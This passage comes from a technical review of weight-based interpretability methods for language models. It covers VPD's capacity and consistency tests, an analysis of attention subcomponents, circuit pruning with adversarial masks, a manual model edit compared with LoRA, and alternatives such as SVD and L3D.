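Bushnaq and colleagues justify the threshold by its small effect on the model's predictions, since dropping all subcomponents with importances up to 0.1 raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. This is reasonable, but the test therefore counts fewer subcomponents as active than the figure of 205 per token, which includes every importance above zero. Removing weak activations from both methods would make the comparison fairer, although batch top-k already discards many of a transcoder's weakest ones.

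Intruder detection also tests only whether a part's examples have something in common, not what the part does to the model's computation. When applied to sparse autoencoders, automatic measures often fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones, so running VPD on a copy of the target model with random weights would be a useful control. Because VPD's importances come from a large separate network, the coherence may partly reflect patterns that network has found in the text.

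To get more readable descriptions of the parts, Bushnaq and colleagues had Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro write labels of about eight words for the 10,000 subcomponents that activate most often. For each one, they gave Gemini up to 30 examples, with 20 tokens of context on either side, and lists of the tokens most closely associated with the subcomponent. The labels can miss simple patterns. For example, two query subcomponents mostly activate just after the first token of a sequence, but Gemini left this out of both labels.

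### Capacity

To test whether VPD avoids feature splitting in practice, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available (about 19,000 to about 156,000) and counted how many were alive.

The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, including the original. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same, so VPD didn't keep the count down by making either worse. In the transcoders, by contrast, the number of alive latents grew roughly in line with dictionary size. Bushnaq and colleagues report a similarly stable count for every other model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy models and a two-layer language model trained on simple stories.

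These counts use a different definition of "alive" from the earlier figure of 9,972. Here a subcomponent is alive if it activates at least once per million tokens, whereas before, its average importance had to exceed one in a million. An importance can't exceed 1, so a subcomponent that met the old definition must have had an importance above zero on more than one token per million. If any importance above zero counted as activation, the new definition would therefore include every subcomponent that the old one did. The lower count suggests that the capacity test didn't count small importances as activation, or that it used different data.

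Elsewhere in the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues recommend average importance as the better measure, because subcomponents often have very small, meaningless importances. It would be good to repeat the capacity test with that measure, but changing the definition seems unlikely to turn a flat line into one that rises eightfold.

The flat count is all the more notable because VPD's frequency penalty rewards splitting. It suggests that the ablations counteract this, as intended.

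In a second test, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that parts write to, counting two parts as a match if their write directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. If a large dictionary has several latents where a small one has a single latent, that latent should have several matches in the large dictionary. The test found that 57% of the latents in the smaller per-layer transcoder had more than one match in the larger one. Only 2.7% of subcomponents in the half-size VPD run had more than one match in the run with four times the original capacity.

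The figure for the transcoders supports the claim that they split features. The figure for VPD is less informative, because the subcomponents without multiple matches include those with no match at all, which are probably common. The next test shows that even between runs of the same size, the best match for a subcomponent's write direction has an average similarity of only 0.48, which is below the threshold.

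### Consistency between runs

If a method finds a network's real parts, we might expect it to find the same parts every time we run it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method from five random starting points, matched each part with the most similar part in another run, and averaged the cosine similarities.

| Parts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
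| Cross-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD before training, either direction | 0.13 |

Whole subcomponents match less well than their separate read and write directions, with an average similarity of 0.28. Much of this drop occurs because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions, and 0.52 × 0.48 is about 0.25. The separate directions are therefore the fairer comparison with transcoder latents. Even so, a similarity of 0.48 corresponds to an angle of about 61°, while 0.81 corresponds to 36°.

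Standard transcoders are clearly more consistent than VPD. The training target may explain this, since both kinds of transcoder become much less consistent when they train only on the final output, as VPD does. Reproducing the activations at every layer leaves a method with less freedom than reproducing the output alone. Bushnaq and colleagues trained one version of VPD to match the hidden activations too. This lowered the average squared error in those activations under random masks from 0.41 to 0.33, but a single run can't show whether the parts would become more consistent.

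If a network has many equally faithful decompositions, as they think possible, full consistency between runs isn't necessary. But then VPD's parts can't be the model's unique mechanisms in the way that the columns of the weight matrix were for the toy models. The averages may also hide a core of subcomponents that recur reliably. Research on sparse autoencoders found that the latents that recur between runs account for most of what the autoencoder does, and the same could be true of subcomponents. Weighting each subcomponent by how often it is important would be a simple check.

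### Replications and larger models

The researchers who developed VPD made all these measurements, almost all of them on one small model. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated the comparison with transcoders. Goodfire has released the code and the decomposition, so other researchers could repeat most of the tests without training anything new.

The follow-up work so far has mostly used the same decomposition, including Mayner's clustering experiment and a Goodfire study of fine-tuning, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*. A commenter on that study asked whether a sparse autoencoder would have worked as well. The author didn't run a comparison, and replied that it was unclear what the equivalent experiment would be because an autoencoder's directions aren't directions in weight space. This difficulty will affect many attempts to compare the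 two approaches on practical tasks.

*SVD and VPD* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), posted on a personal blog the day after Goodfire published the VPD paper, describes what seems to be the only outside attempt to apply VPD to a much larger model. The pseudonymous author decomposed ten MLP matrices from five layers of an instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter model. The run stopped at step 11,800 of a planned 50,000 because of its cost. By then, the number of active subcomponents in three matrices from the later layers had fallen from around 60 to between two and five. In a matrix from an early layer, it had risen from 59 to 93.

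bigsnarfdude concludes that fine-tuning made simple changes in those later layers and a complicated one in the early layer. The experiment can't show this, because it decomposed the whole fine-tuned matrices rather than the changes that fine-tuning made to them. It also used only 128 subcomponents per matrix, although one of the two kinds of matrix measures 5,120 by 13,696 and can have a rank of 5,120. The subcomponents can't come close to adding up to such a matrix, so nearly all of it must stay in the remainder. A layer that seems to need two subcomponents may simply be one that the model can do without. The adversary's damage also fluctuated during the run, and its lowest reported value was 1.72, about twice the 0.83 that Goodfire's decomposition reached after 20 steps. (The post doesn't give the number of steps, so the two values aren't strictly comparable.) The attempt shows that the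 code can run on part of a large model, but it says little about whether the method works there.

VPD's developers said on its release that they thought parameter decomposition was more or less ready for models that people care about. Their advice for larger models suggests that decomposing them will take a lot of compute. The importance network will probably have to grow with the target model, and deeper models may need an adversary that takes more steps. If the importance network stayed eight times as large as its target, a model with eight billion parameters would need one with 64 billion. A better design might avoid this. Decomposing a model only for the inputs being studied, as researchers have since begun to do, might also avoid it.

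## What do the parts show about attention, circuits and editing?

A decomposition can reproduce a model's predictions without showing how its parts work together. In their decomposed 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues studied one attention layer in detail, traced a few predictions from input to output, and changed the model's behaviour by hand. Most of the evidence comes from removing parts and measuring what changes.

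### Attention scores as sums of pairs

How much one token attends to an earlier one depends on a score. The query matrix turns the later token's vector into a query, and the key matrix turns the earlier token's vector into a key. The score is the inner product of the query and the key. A function called softmax then converts all of a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each of the six heads in a layer has its own section of both matrices and its own softmax.

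VPD writes both matrices as sums of rank-one subcomponents. Multiplying these sums out gives the score in head $h$ as a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent $c$ and one key subcomponent $c'$:

$$z^h_{t,t'} = \sum_{c,\,c'} \big(v_{Q,c}^\top x_t\big)\,\big((u^h_{Q,c})^\top R_{t-t'}\,u^h_{K,c'}\big)\,\big(v_{K,c'}^\top x_{t'}\big).$$

The first bracket is how strongly the query subcomponent reads from the later token's vector $x_t$, and the last is how strongly the key subcomponent reads from the earlier token's vector $x_{t'}$. The middle bracket compares the two write directions within head $h$, after the rotation $R_{t-t'}$ that encodes position, so it depends only on the weights and the distance between the tokens. If any of the three factors is zero, the pair of subcomponents contributes nothing.

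Strictly, the sum includes the dead subcomponents and the remainders, but only a few pairs should matter much. Bushnaq and colleagues focus on layer 1, the second layer, since they number layers and heads from 0. It has 15 alive query and 48 alive key subcomponents, which make 720 pairs.

They calculate a static interaction strength from the middle bracket to see which pairs could matter without running the model on any text. They scale it by the lengths of the two read directions and give it the sign that the pair's contribution usually has. They also standardise the results within each head, because each head has its own softmax and raw scores can't be compared across heads. For a particular text, the pair's actual contribution to the score is the product of all three brackets.

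The rotation lets a pair favour certain distances. It turns different pairs of dimensions at different speeds, so the middle bracket is a sum of cosine waves that vary with the distance between tokens. If these waves peak together at short distances and then go out of phase, the pair raises the scores of nearby tokens and has little effect on distant ones.

### Attending to the previous token

Many language models have an attention head that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model, head 1 of layer 1 puts about 60% of its attention on that token on average. But several other heads in the layer also attend to it, so an individual head may not be the right unit for explaining this behaviour.

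Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 have the largest weights in their matrices and are causally important most often, on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Their static interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. This pattern is clearest in head 1, where both have their largest weights, but it also appears in other heads.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the connection by removing query subcomponents and averaging the attention patterns over a set of prompts. Without query 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any of the other query subcomponents made no visible difference. The others matter on fewer tokens, though, so averaging over all tokens could hide their effects. Removing query 316 also removes its pairings with every key subcomponent, not just with key 329.

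A more specific test subtracts only this pair's contribution to the scores. In the prompts that Bushnaq and colleagues examined, this destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention had been moderate or strong. This result is good evidence that the pair produces the behaviour across several heads at once.

The spread of the weights is weaker evidence. Most query and key subcomponents in the layer have some weight in every head, but a subcomponent covers all the heads by default. The importance penalty also favours sharing, since one subcomponent that serves six heads adds one unit to the penalty, while six separate ones would add six. Whether heads that respond to the same direction perform one computation or several similar ones is partly a matter of description, and VPD's objective favours counting them as one.

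The heads don't seem to collect the same information from the previous token. Each can read from only 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and the subspaces they read from overlap about as much as random ones would, or slightly less. Together, the heads may therefore carry forward more information than any single head could. Bushnaq and colleagues describe these effects as very weak.

Query 316 also pairs with key 119, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and other boundaries. This interaction tends to be strongest at longer distances, though this varies by head. Head 4 seems to attend to boundaries many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend to boundaries only a few tokens back. Bushnaq and colleagues list the value subcomponents that tend to be important together with key 119, and most have labels about brackets, commas, line breaks or other formatting. The model could use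 this information later to close a bracket or continue a list, but they didn't trace that step in their attention analysis.

### "It is" and "there is"

Query 308 is active less often. It reads strongly from most forms of "to be" and similar linking verbs, such as "seems" and "remains", but it is usually causally important only if "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. In "he was excited", for instance, it reads strongly from "was" but isn't needed.

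The product in the formula explains the difference. Query 308 interacts mainly with key 218, which reads from "it", and key 485, which reads most strongly from "there" but also from "here" and "it". Suppose query 308 has a reading of 5, the middle bracket is 0.2, and key 485 has a reading of 4 at "there". The pair adds 4 to the score, which multiplies the attention weight of "there" about 55 times relative to the other tokens. If the text has "he" instead and the key reading is 0, the same query reading adds nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

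Both pairs work mostly in head 3 and to a lesser extent in head 5. The pairs overlap but are not interchangeable. For example, key 218 responds to the "it" in "make it probable", but key 485 does not. One value subcomponent, labelled as responding to "there", "where" and "here", tends to be important with key 485 but not with key 218.

The pairs are a rather crude grammatical detector, since a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a better model would have learned something cleaner, and they leave open what later layers do with the result. The example shows what comparing a subcomponent's readings and importances can reveal, but it doesn't yet explain any prediction.

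### Measuring influence between subcomponents

To follow a prediction through all four layers, Bushnaq and colleagues draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are subcomponents at particular tokens, and each edge estimates how much one subcomponent directly influenced another on that prompt. Let $a_c = v_c^\top x$ be the reading of subcomponent $c$. The attribution from a source $c'$ to a target $c$ is

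$$\operatorname{attr}(c' \to c) = \Big(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\Big)^{\!*} \cdot a_{c'} \cdot g_{c'}.$$

The derivative measures how fast the target's reading changes with the source's. Multiplying it by the source's reading $a_{c'}$ estimates the source's total influence, and multiplying by the source's causal importance $g_{c'}$ removes sources that aren't needed for that input.

The star means that the gradient from target to source can't flow through any other subcomponent. This matters because the residual stream connects every layer to all later ones, so a source can influence a target both directly and through subcomponents in between. Suppose A has a reading of 1, B's reading is $4a_A$, and C's reading is $2a_A + 3a_B$. The ordinary derivative of C with respect to A is $2 + 3 \times 4 = 14$, which mixes the two routes. With the gradient stopped at B, it is 2. The graph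 then has an edge of 2 from A to C, one of 4 from A to B, and one of $3 \times 4 = 12$ from B to C, so the indirect route appears as a separate chain from A to B to C.

Unlike in APD, ablations determine which parts are selected, and gradients determine only the strength of the edges between them. The edges can still be wrong for the same reasons as APD's attributions, for example when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token.

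### Pruning for one prediction

Even a short prompt needs hundreds of subcomponents, because VPD's importances cover everything the model predicts at every token. To study one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues train a new set of importances on a single prompt, keeping the subcomponents themselves fixed. The new importances start from the values that VPD's importance network gives, and subcomponents that the network marks as unimportant stay at zero. For a chosen next token $y$, the loss is

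$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac12 \log p_{\text{random}}(y) - \tfrac12 \log p_{\text{adversarial}}(y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}},$$

where the two probabilities are what the masked model gives to $y$ under random masks and under masks chosen by an adversary. The importance penalty removes whatever the prediction can do without, and the subcomponents that keep an importance above zero form the graph.

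In VPD's own evaluations, the adversary shares its masks across many texts, but it can't do that with a single prompt. To keep it from exploiting noise, Bushnaq and colleagues let it control only the subcomponents that were important on the original prompt and give all the others random masks.

For comparison, they also prune without random or adversarial masks. Each subcomponent's mask then equals its importance, so training tests only one version of the model. I call this plain masking.

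### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Pruning with an adversary leaves 150 subcomponents, spread over the three tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found two pathways by following the strongest edges backwards from the output.

One circuit carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost". An MLP subcomponent in layer 0 reads the embedding of "princess" and feeds a second MLP subcomponent, which responds to female names and text about women but also to unrelated text, some of it scientific. A value subcomponent in layer 3 reads the second subcomponent's output, and output subcomponent 281 in the same layer writes the result at "lost", where it raises the probability of "her". The query and key subcomponents involved are active on almost every token, so the information seems to travel through the model's general tendency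 to attend to the previous token. Removing output subcomponent 281 from the full model changes the top prediction to "his".

The other pathway starts at "lost". Several verb-related subcomponents in layer 0 feed an MLP subcomponent in layer 2 that responds to verbs in context. In "I'd like to do something like this", the layer 2 subcomponent is important on "do" and on the first "like", which is a verb, but not on the second "like". It feeds another subcomponent that raises the probability of pronouns. Bushnaq and colleagues say this last subcomponent favours object pronouns, but the same pathway also appears when the model predicts "his", which can't be the object of a verb, so their description may be too narrow.

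Pruning with plain masking leaves only six subcomponents, which match the main parts of these two pathways almost exactly. It looks like an ideal explanation, short and easy to interpret. The probabilities that the two graphs give to "her" are:

| | Plain masking | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

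The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", and under plain masking they give it a higher probability than the full model does. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost", with a probability of 0.895 under plain masking but only 0.275 under random masks. But an adversary that can fully or partly restore any of the discarded subcomponents reduces the probability of "her" to almost zero. Pruning with random masks and no adversary left 14 subcomponents, which also failed against an adversary.

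None of the six parts belongs to a query or key matrix, so under plain masking every attention score is zero and every head spreads its attention evenly. With only three tokens, "princess" still gets a third of the attention, which is evidently enough. The small graph therefore gives the right answer but leaves out an obvious step, which is how the model attends to "princess".

The results for "The prince lost" were similar. The model predicts "his" with a probability of 0.512. Pruning with an adversary leaves a graph of 160 subcomponents, which still gives "his" a probability of 0.383 under adversarial masks. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess graph, 95 also appear in this one at the same tokens, including the verb pathway but not the one for femaleness. Pruning with plain masking again leaves six subcomponents, which again fail under adversarial masks.

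The four subcomponents that carry information from "prince" respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. Running "The princess lost" with only the six subcomponents from the prince prompt makes the model predict "his". Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them. The result of removing output subcomponent 281 fits this idea. However, the princess test used subcomponents selected for producing "his" and left out the female pathway. Prompts with subjects of no particular gender would test the idea better.

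### What plain masking misses

A discarded subcomponent can matter even if the prediction survives its removal. Suppose the six subcomponents give "her" a score of 2 and its only rival a score of 0, which softmax turns into a probability of 88% for "her". Two other subcomponents raise and lower the rival's score by 5, respectively. They cancel in the full model, so removing both changes nothing and plain masking discards them. If an adversary keeps the first and removes the second, the probability of "her" drops to 5%. The model's prediction therefore depends on the second subcomponent to cancel the first, and an explanation without them leaves out this dependence.

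Bushnaq and colleagues think something similar happens with the princess prompt, where the six subcomponents fail to suppress pathways that lead to other words. They expect the same problem in much of the existing work on subnetworks. If they are right, many published circuits can reproduce a behaviour but omit much of the computation behind it.

This seems plausible but is a large extrapolation from a handful of prompts in one small model. Other studies often mask whole heads or neurons, which are far fewer than VPD's subcomponents, and require one circuit to work on many examples. Both practices make accidental solutions less likely. Running the adversary on some well-known circuits would test this directly. A circuit that failed would still show which parts suffice for a behaviour, but nobody could safely treat the remaining parts as irrelevant.

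Bushnaq and colleagues point out that plainly masked graphs often perform better than the target model, and count this as another sign of unfaithfulness. But their own 150-part graph gives "her" a probability of 1.000 under plain masking, which is even further from the model's 0.586. This is partly because the loss rewards the highest possible probability for the chosen token. They describe an alternative loss that rewards matching the model's whole distribution, which would make the comparison cleaner.

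The penalty also affects the size of the graphs. The six-part graph had a penalty weight of 1, compared with 0.09 for the 150-part graph, so some of the difference in size comes from the penalty rather than the adversary. The settings for the bracket prompt described below are much closer, and the gap is still large.

The 150-part graph is also incomplete. Its probability of 0.443 under attack is below the model's own, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as evidence that it still lacks some of the relevant computation. The adversary used in pruning takes only four steps. The decomposition as a whole fails when a search runs for 160 steps, so a longer search might break this graph too. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret only the strongest pathways, leaving the other subcomponents unexplained.

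### Closing a bracket

The second case study shows attention layers working in sequence. Given `< u , v`, the model predicts `>` with a probability of 0.547, so it must have kept track of which kind of bracket is open. The graph has 158 subcomponents when pruned with an adversary at a penalty weight of 0.05, and 14 when pruned with plain masking at a weight of 0.1. A third graph, for the prediction of `>` directly after `u`, still had 162 subcomponents when pruned with an adversary at a weight of 0.1.

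In layer 1, query 316 is active again at `v`. Its main partners, keys 329 and 119, are both in the graph at `<`, so the attention to the bracket comes partly from the preference for recent tokens and partly from the preference for boundaries. Output subcomponents then add information at `v` that an angle bracket is open. In layer 2, two query subcomponents at `v` receive strong attributions from these outputs. These queries pair with key subcomponents that respond to opening brackets and quotation marks, so layer 1 seems to supply information that helps layer 2 attend to the right token.

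The ablations are consistent with this account. Removing the graph's layer 1 attention outputs from the full model at `v` lowers the probability of `>` from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing its layer 2 attention outputs lowers it to 0.02 and raises the probability of `)` from 0.079 to 0.279, as if the model still predicted a closing bracket but had lost the information about which one. But the results could be similar if each layer independently supplied part of the answer. The evidence that layer 1 feeds layer 2 comes mainly from the attributions, and the layer 2 queries also receive strong attributions directly from layer 0. Blocking only the path from the layer 1 outputs to the layer 2 queries would distinguish between the two explanations.

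We would not have guessed any of this from the 14-part graph. Bushnaq and colleagues trace a route through it from `<` through layer 0 to the values of layer 2, without using layer 1's attention. Plain masking is misleading even on the larger graph. If we remove the layer 1 attention outputs from that graph, `>` still has a probability of about 1.000 under plain masking, but 0.021 under adversarial masking.

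This prompt is also one of the few cases where VPD's clustering is used. One value subcomponent in layer 1 and two in layer 2 belong to the same component, and all three respond mainly to opening angle brackets. The method was meant to find cross-layer mechanisms like this, but the only evidence here is that the three subcomponents are important on the same tokens.

### Turning emoticons into surprised faces

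If a subcomponent really is a piece of the model's machinery, changing it should change the model in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as `:o`. A simple rule about tokens wouldn't work, since a colon usually isn't the start of an emoticon. They found six subcomponents in the second MLP matrix of layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They picked one and replaced its write direction $u$:

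$$W' = W - \Big(u + \alpha\,\frac{e_o}{\lVert e_o\rVert}\Big)v^\top.$$

Here $e_o$ is the direction that raises the model's prediction of "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The read direction $v$ stays the same, so the subcomponent still responds to emoticons but now writes "o". The formula has a minus sign before $\alpha$ because this subcomponent's readings on emoticons are negative. The edit needs no training beyond the decomposition.

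The formula also implies side effects. On any token whose vector isn't exactly perpendicular to $v$, the edited subcomponent writes a little of the "o" direction and no longer writes what $u$ contributed. A larger $\alpha$ increases the intended effect and the unwanted "o" output in the same proportion.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the edit's side effects as the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions. One measure covers the 20 tokens on either side of each token where the subcomponent is causally important, and the other covers all tokens in the dataset where it isn't. They compared the edit with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form of fine-tuning that trains a low-rank matrix and adds it to the original weights. They trained LoRAs for the same matrix on 10 or 947 short passages, using one loss to predict "o" at the emoticon and another to keep the other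 predictions unchanged.

| | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 10 examples | Better than the manual edit | Worse than the manual edit |
| LoRA, 947 examples | Better than the manual edit | Better than the manual edit |

So the manual edit outperforms the LoRA only when training examples are scarce, and only on text unlike those examples. Bushnaq and colleagues think manual editing is promising when labelled data is hard to get or when the edit itself should be interpretable. The comparison doesn't quite show the first advantage, because they used the subcomponent's importances to find the LoRA's training passages. The decomposition also needed about 13 billion tokens of training, which makes sense only if it is used for many edits.

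Goodfire says the edited model predicts all emoticons as shocked faces, but the reported score is only the average probability of "o" on tokens where the edited subcomponent is active. Five other subcomponents respond to the beginnings of emoticons, so the score could miss emoticons that depend mainly on those.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the emoticon example because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that dealt only with emoticons. By contrast, one of the subcomponents that carries femaleness in the princess prompt also responds to scientific text, so rewriting it could affect how the model handles that text too.

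The researchers used the first interpretable editing method they tried, so better ones may exist. The layer after the edited matrix may turn the added direction into unwanted effects. One could choose a write direction that disturbs that layer less, or train a LoRA restricted to the read or write directions of chosen subcomponents.

### From influence to computation

An attribution graph records how strongly parts influenced one another on one prompt, but we can't calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Goodfire calls it "a rough approximation" of how strongly the subcomponents interact. Suppose a source has a reading of 1 and an attribution of 2 to its target. The target's reading might be twice the source's or the square of it, because both functions have a slope of 2 at 1. If the source's reading rises to 3, the first function gives 6 and the second gives 9. To predict what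 the model does on new inputs, we need to know the function as well as the attribution.

This should be fairly easy for the query, key and value matrices and for an MLP's first matrix, because their inputs are sums of earlier parts' outputs, apart from a rescaling of the whole vector. It should be harder for an MLP's second matrix, because 3,072 neurons lie between the two matrices, and each can respond nonlinearly to all of the first matrix's subcomponents at once. The attention pattern creates a similar difficulty for the output matrix.

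Bushnaq and colleagues hope that these interactions are simpler than they might be. Unrelated circuits that interact at the neurons would disturb each other's results, so training should discourage it. As a first check, they estimated how much each subcomponent $c'$ of an MLP's first matrix interferes with another, $c$:

$$I_{c,c'} = \frac{\sum_i |u_{i,c}|\,|u_{i,c'}|}{\sum_i u_{i,c}^2} \cdot \frac{\sum_t |g_{t,c}\,a_{t,c}|\,|g_{t,c'}\,a_{t,c'}|}{\sum_t (g_{t,c}\,a_{t,c})^2},$$

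where $i$ runs over neurons and $t$ over tokens. The first fraction is large if both write to the same neurons, and the second if both are important and strongly active at the same time. A subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1.

In layer 0, most values are far below 1. Many of the large ones are between subcomponents that the clustering had already grouped together, or involve a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. If that pattern holds, researchers could study the neurons' behaviour in small blocks. But the measure is crude, as its developers stress, and it doesn't account for whether an interaction changes the model's output.

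Layer 1's MLP has particularly many interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues see as a possible further sign that VPD's decomposition of that layer is "somewhat pathological". Their attention analysis relies mostly on this layer. The interaction measure doesn't cover attention matrices, and the ablation of the previous-token pair is separate evidence, but the finer claims about which subcomponent does what in layer 1 need checking in another decomposition.

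## How do other ways of splitting weights differ?

VPD needs a long training run, an adversary and an importance network larger than the model it explains. Other methods split weights with less compute, and one line of research avoids splitting by training networks whose weights are simple from the start. We can compare them by the same four properties as before: parameter faithfulness, minimality, simplicity and mechanistic faithfulness.

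### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the cheapest option, because it needs no training and no data. It writes a weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,$$

with perpendicular read directions $v_i$ and perpendicular write directions $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how much the matrix stretches a vector that points along $v_i$. The parts come in order of size, and the first $k$ of them approximate $W$ at least as closely as any other matrix of rank $k$.

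Researchers can interpret a write direction by comparing it with every token's embedding and listing the closest matches. In GPT-2-medium, many lists have an obvious theme, such as politics or places, especially in later layers. One direction has words about fire at one end and ice at the other. Random matrices give no such themes, so the themes must come from training.

*Beyond Components* (2025) splits individual attention heads and MLP layers into singular directions, whereas circuit studies usually treat each head or layer as indivisible. It reports that one head or layer can contain several independent computations. Its test tasks include indirect object identification, where a model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) splits MLP matrices in the same way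 and presents the results as an alternative to sparse autoencoders and cross-layer transcoders, which take a lot of compute and only approximate the model.

These results are good evidence that a direction in the weights can be a better unit than a whole head. They are weaker evidence that the singular directions are the right ones. As the six-weight network showed, perpendicular parts can't match features in superposition. The directions can also be unstable when two singular values are close. Take the matrix

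$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose singular directions are the two axes. Changing both zeros to 0.005 rotates these directions by 22.5°, although the matrix does almost the same thing as before. An interpretation of either direction would have to change a lot, while an interpretation of the pair could stay the same.

SVD also ignores everything that happens after the matrix, including nonlinearities. Suppose a matrix feeds two ReLU neurons. Its largest part has a singular value of 10 and feeds only the first neuron, which has a bias of −20. The other part has a singular value of 1 and feeds the second neuron, which has no bias. If the inputs never exceed 1, the first neuron never switches on. SVD still ranks that neuron's part first, although removing it would change nothing.

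*Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) compares the singular values of pretrained transformers' weight matrices with those expected of random matrices. The largest singular values differ from the random prediction, as expected, but so do some of the smallest. The directions for these small values overlap with important directions in the activations, which suggests that they hold learned information. A method that discards the smallest parts may therefore remove information the model uses.

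SVD satisfies parameter faithfulness exactly, and its parts are as simple as SPD's. But it can't favour parts that are useful on few inputs, and it doesn't test what happens when some parts are missing. In the toy induction head that Christensen and Smith decomposed, SPD needed fewer parts than SVD to match the output.

### Reconstructing gradients

Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) does take the rest of the network into account. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) decompose gradients instead of weights to find directions in parameter space that affect the output on some inputs but have little effect on others.

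For each input $x$, L3D picks the output $y$ that the network gives on another, randomly chosen input. It then calculates

$$g = \nabla_W\, D\big(f(x \mid W),\, y\big),$$

which shows how a small change to each weight would move the output on $x$ towards or away from $y$. L3D needs this second output because the distance between an output and itself is already at its minimum, so its gradient would be zero.

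A linear map $V_{\text{in}}$ turns the gradient into one number per direction. L3D keeps the largest numbers in the batch, sets the rest to zero and uses a second map, $V_{\text{out}}$, to turn them back into a gradient. Training minimises the relative error

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert g - V_{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V_{\text{in}}\,g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert},$$

where $\Lambda$ stands for the step that drops the small numbers. The columns of $V_{\text{out}}$ are the directions L3D has found. The method is much like a sparse autoencoder for gradients, except that each direction has a low rank and can span several weight matrices.

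This loss doesn't require the directions to add up to the weights. Consider a model that computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with weights 3 and −2 and only one input nonzero at a time. With squared error as the distance, every gradient is a multiple of $(x_1, x_2)$, so it lies along one of the two axes. L3D would find these axes as directions with length 1 and arbitrary signs. Their sum is $(\pm1, \pm1)$ instead of $(3, -2)$, and weights of 5 and 7 would have given the same directions. In a network with nonlinearities, the gradients also depend on the weights, but they still show which changes to the weights matter rather than how much of each direction the network contains.

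Removing one of L3D's parts is hard because the method doesn't determine how much to subtract. Chrisman and colleagues instead move the weights a chosen distance along a direction and measure which outputs change.

The first tests of L3D used toy models. In the superposition model with five features and two hidden dimensions, L3D found one direction per feature, with a relative error of 19%. Some of the error came from interference between features that were on at the same time. A second model had to output linear combinations of its ten inputs, so its computations shared weights. L3D again found one direction per input, with an error of 6.4%. The combinations calculated from its directions correlated well with the true ones ($r^2 = 0.92$).

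In a third model, inputs came in groups of five that were always active together. L3D found a direction for each group and left the spare directions unused. But rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients almost as well as rank-five directions, so reconstruction error is of little use for judging how large a mechanism is.

The hardest toy model squared each of five inputs using four hidden layers. L3D separated the five functions, but the error was 32%. Chrisman and colleagues kept the share of active directions at 10% in every experiment, which allows only half a direction per input when there are five directions in total. Even so, moving the weights along one direction mostly affected the matching output, even over fairly large distances.

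They then decomposed an attention block from the middle of TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories. With 100 directions, L3D had an error of 40%, but many of the directions seemed to have a clear role. One was most relevant after "Once upon", where the next word is "a", and another after "Thank", where it is "you". A third affected the names that follow "Lily and". The ten directions in the main results are cherry-picked, but the paper also lists all the others that were active, most of which the researchers considered interpretable. They ran the experiment with little compute and almost no tuning, so the error may be due more to the settings than to the method.

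L3D meets a version of minimality, because it has to reconstruct each gradient from a few directions, and a version of simplicity, because the researchers limit the rank in advance. It doesn't meet parameter faithfulness. Unlike APD, it never runs the network with only the chosen parts, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that those parts can produce the output. Like APD's attributions, its gradients can miss effects that appear only after a large change to the weights. Chrisman and colleagues list this as a basic challenge and suspect that gradients work as well as they do because large networks have more weights than they need.

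The method may be more useful for changing a model than for explaining one. Its developers suggest fine-tuning a model only along directions related to an unwanted behaviour, such as flattery or excessive refusals, though they haven't tried this yet. This doesn't require the directions to sum to anything.

### Splitting by curvature

Another approach is to find which directions matter on average over a dataset, instead of reconstructing each example's gradient. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, 2025) used this approach to separate the weights a model needs to recite memorised text from those it needs for more general skills.

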